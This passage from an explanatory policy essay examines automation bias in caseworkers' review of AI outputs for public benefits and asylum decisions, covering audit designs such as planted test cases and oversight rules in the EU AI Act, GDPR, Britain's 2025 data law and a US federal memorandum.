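| What is true of the cases | Errors caught, 2 minutes on all 50 | Errors caught, 10 minutes on the 10 riskiest |
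|---|---|---|
| The risk ranking is useless, so 1 of the 5 errors is in the top ten | 2.3 | 1.0 |
| 3 of the 5 errors are in the top ten | 2.3 | 2.9 |
| 4 of the 5 errors are in the top ten | 2.3 | 3.8 |
| The ranking is useless, and the first 4 minutes of any check find nothing | 0 | 0.8 |

Whether to concentrate checking time on the ten riskiest cases depends mainly on how well the cases are ranked. Concentrating the time is better only if those ten contain at least nearly half of the errors. It also depends on how long a check needs to be. If a caseworker needs four minutes to open and read the file before any error can show up, two-minute checks catch nothing, and it is better to spend the time on ten cases, even if they are picked at random.

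The example assumes that all errors do equal harm and are equally easy to find. It also compares only two plans. In the second row, spending about 6.8 minutes on each of the ten riskiest cases and 48 seconds on each of the rest would catch the most errors, slightly more than three.

An agency might rank cases by the tool's own confidence, but then any error the tool makes with high confidence falls among the 40 unchecked cases. To find out how often this happens, the caseworker could use one of the ten full checks on a case drawn at random from those 40. An office of 50 caseworkers, each handling 20 cases a day, would complete more than 4,000 of these random checks in a year.

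### Finding out which errors get through

Random full checks, unlike risk-based ones, are mainly for estimating how many AI errors the office accepts. They catch few errors. The person doing them should read the evidence and reach a decision before seeing the AI output, because the veterans' department's quality reviewers reported that faulty summaries were 100% accurate. If the tool is wrong in 10% of cases, 1,000 full checks would turn up about 100 wrong outputs, enough to estimate the share that staff accept to within about ten percentage points.

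Planted test cases produce the same information faster. Managers put old files with known outcomes into the queue, attach an AI output with a deliberate error, and intercept the decision before it affects anyone. Airport security does something similar by inserting pictures of fake weapons into X-rays of real bags. If one case in 50 were a test, the hypothetical office at 20 cases per caseworker would see 20 tests a day and use 2% of its casework time on them. Collecting the 384 wrong outputs from the earlier calculation would take about 19 working days, so comparing one busy month with one quiet month would be enough. Some of the planted errors should be omissions, or the results will overstate how well caseworkers catch errors.

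Testing people with planted errors may also make them check more. Kupfer and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which people checked a system more carefully after encountering its errors. But in one study that Romeo and Conti describe, people who first encountered a system's weaknesses made fewer errors but underestimated what it could do. In another, feedback meant to match people's trust to the system's reliability did not help. An agency that plants errors should therefore count needless overrides as well. It should also use the results to adjust workloads before using them to judge individuals.

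Some tools, such as the Home Office's enforcement tool, require a reason only when staff reject a recommendation, so rejecting takes more work than accepting. An agency can equalise the work by making acceptance harder or overrides easier. If staff had 60 minutes for checking in a day, a two-minute note on each of 20 accepted outputs would use 40 of them. A shorter override form would take less staff time, as would asking, for both acceptances and overrides, only for the number of the page that settled the matter. Staff could still copy a page number from the AI output, so the random checks would have to cover page numbers too.

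These measures work only if managers track the share of wrong outputs that staff accept, which an agency can know only if it audits outputs or plants errors in them. A manager worried about rubber-stamping might instead require staff to override 10% of outputs. If only 5% are wrong, at least half of those overrides will be mistakes, and staff can meet the target without catching a single error.

### What the law requires

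The European Union's AI Act mentions automation bias by name in its human oversight rule, which the European Commission's *Article 14* page reproduces. The rule applies to "high-risk" systems, which include many tools for public benefits, asylum and law enforcement. Providers, the organisations that develop these systems, must design them so that people can oversee them effectively. The people assigned to oversee a system must be able to understand its limits, interpret and override its output, and stay aware of the "possible tendency of automatically relying or over-relying" on that output.

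The experiment with job applicants suggests that awareness is a weak requirement. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, point out that the duty also falls on the wrong party. Providers control the screen and the instructions, but the agency that uses the system controls workload. They warn that providers may treat notifying users as enough to meet the duty, and that providers can assess some systems as not high-risk because they only support a human decision, even though people may over-rely on that support. A summary tool might escape the rule this way.

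The European Commission's *Article 26* requires agencies themselves to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, "as well as the necessary support". Support could include enough time, but the article also leaves agencies free to organise their own resources. The Act's closest equivalent to a staffing rule requires two competent people to separately confirm a match from certain biometric identification systems. However, EU or national law can waive this requirement for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum, which are among the areas where officials are most likely to use such systems.

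Enforcement will be difficult. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) argues that traditional compliance tests can't easily deal with duties of this kind. Laux and Ruschemeier explain that one bad decision can't establish automation bias, because psychologists need many decisions with known right outcomes to detect it. They say experts could instead examine the conditions of review, including time stamps that suggest inattention. Agencies must keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months, which would help if the logs record when officials opened and accepted each output.

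These duties do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them in July 2026. CADE's *AI Omnibus enters into force across the European Union* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for high-risk uses such as benefits and asylum, and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as lifts. According to the National Law Review, the duties for the first group had been due to start in August 2026. FEDIL, a Luxembourg business federation, gives 2 August 2030 as the final deadline for certain high-risk systems that public authorities use.

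Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation already gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects. A caseworker's signature may not take a decision outside this rule. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice held that a credit score from SCHUFA, a German credit agency, can itself be an automated decision if the lender's final decision depends decisively on it. Laux and Ruschemeier conclude that an agency could meet the AI Act's oversight duties and still be making automated decisions under Article 22.

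This gives agencies a reason to care whether staff really review the AI output. If staff almost never depart from it, the agency would be open to the argument that the output decides the case. However, one exception to Article 22 allows a government to authorise automated decisions by law if it provides suitable safeguards.

Britain's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 treats a decision as solely automated if there is no "meaningful human involvement". Anyone judging whether involvement was meaningful must consider how far the decision relied on profiling, and ministers can make regulations about what counts. The Act permits automated decisions more widely than before, but sets tighter limits on those that use sensitive data such as health records. People affected can ask for human intervention and contest the result. It is still debatable whether a caseworker who spends three minutes on an AI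 summary is meaningfully involved.

In an April 2025 memorandum, the US Office of Management and Budget told federal agencies to apply minimum practices to "high-impact" AI, which includes tools that serve as a principal basis for decisions with legal or similarly significant effects. Agencies must test these tools before use, monitor them, train their operators and provide suitable human oversight. The memorandum covers the Department of Veterans Affairs but does not directly bind state unemployment offices.

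| Rule | Minimum time for review | Staffing | Proof that review catches errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | None | Competent, trained and supported people; two for some biometric matches, with exceptions | Oversight must be effective, but the Act sets no test |
| EU data protection rule and SCHUFA judgment | None | None | None in advance; a court can examine how far the output determined the decision |
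| Britain's 2025 Act | None | None | Involvement must be meaningful, but the Act sets no error-catching test |
| US federal memorandum | None | Trained operators | Testing and monitoring of the AI, with no set measure of accepted errors |

An agency could raise each caseworker's load from 12 cases a day to 20 without breaching a numerical limit in any of these rules.

### Should people review these decisions at all?

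Ben Green, who studies government algorithms at the University of Michigan, thinks rules requiring human oversight of algorithms can do harm. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021, revised 2022), he surveyed 41 policies and argued that they assume people can oversee algorithms effectively, when research suggests they often can't. A human review requirement then creates a false sense of security. It lets an agency adopt a faulty tool that it might otherwise have had to reject, and when the tool fails, the blame falls on the front-line worker who approved its output.

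Hindi (2025) quotes Green as saying that human overseers are often "on a tight schedule" with many cases to review. Green proposes institutional oversight instead. Before using an algorithm, an agency would have to justify it, show evidence that any human review would work, and submit the justification and the evidence to public scrutiny. Heavy workloads strengthen the argument for this, because the agency that sets the caseload also benefits from the caseworker's sign-off.

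The child welfare workers in Allegheny County show that officials can sometimes oversee algorithms successfully. But they worked in favourable conditions, so their success may not carry over to other offices, which supports Green's demand for evidence about each particular office.

Laux and Ruschemeier would repair human review through the technical standards that support the AI Act. They want these standards to refer to current research on how people use AI, and they would hold agencies responsible as well as providers. They suggest that the "gold standard" could be to test each oversight arrangement for automation bias, but they expect lawmakers to find this too expensive to require for every high-risk system. A large agency may be able to afford it, since planted cases at the rate described above would take about 2% of casework time. The remaining disagreement with Green is mostly about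 timing, because he wants the evidence before an agency adopts the tool, while standards could also allow it to come later.

A more radical response is to automate simple cases fully and give people only the hard ones. If hurried caseworkers accept nearly every output on simple cases, removing their review loses little protection and makes it clear that the agency is responsible, not the caseworker. Canada's visa system limits the risk by never letting the model refuse an application, but automation can still lead to improper payments, as it did with the veterans' department's payments to survivors.

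Someone also has to decide which cases are simple, and a case can look simple because the tool has missed a complication. People may be able to ask for a human to reconsider a wrong automated decision, but many won't know it is wrong. Automation would give the remaining cases more attention only if the agency kept its staff. If 400 of the hypothetical office's 600 daily cases were decided automatically, its 50 caseworkers would have 105 minutes for each of the other 200. If the agency then cut its caseworkers to 17, they would again have about 35 minutes a case, and no easy cases on which to make up time.
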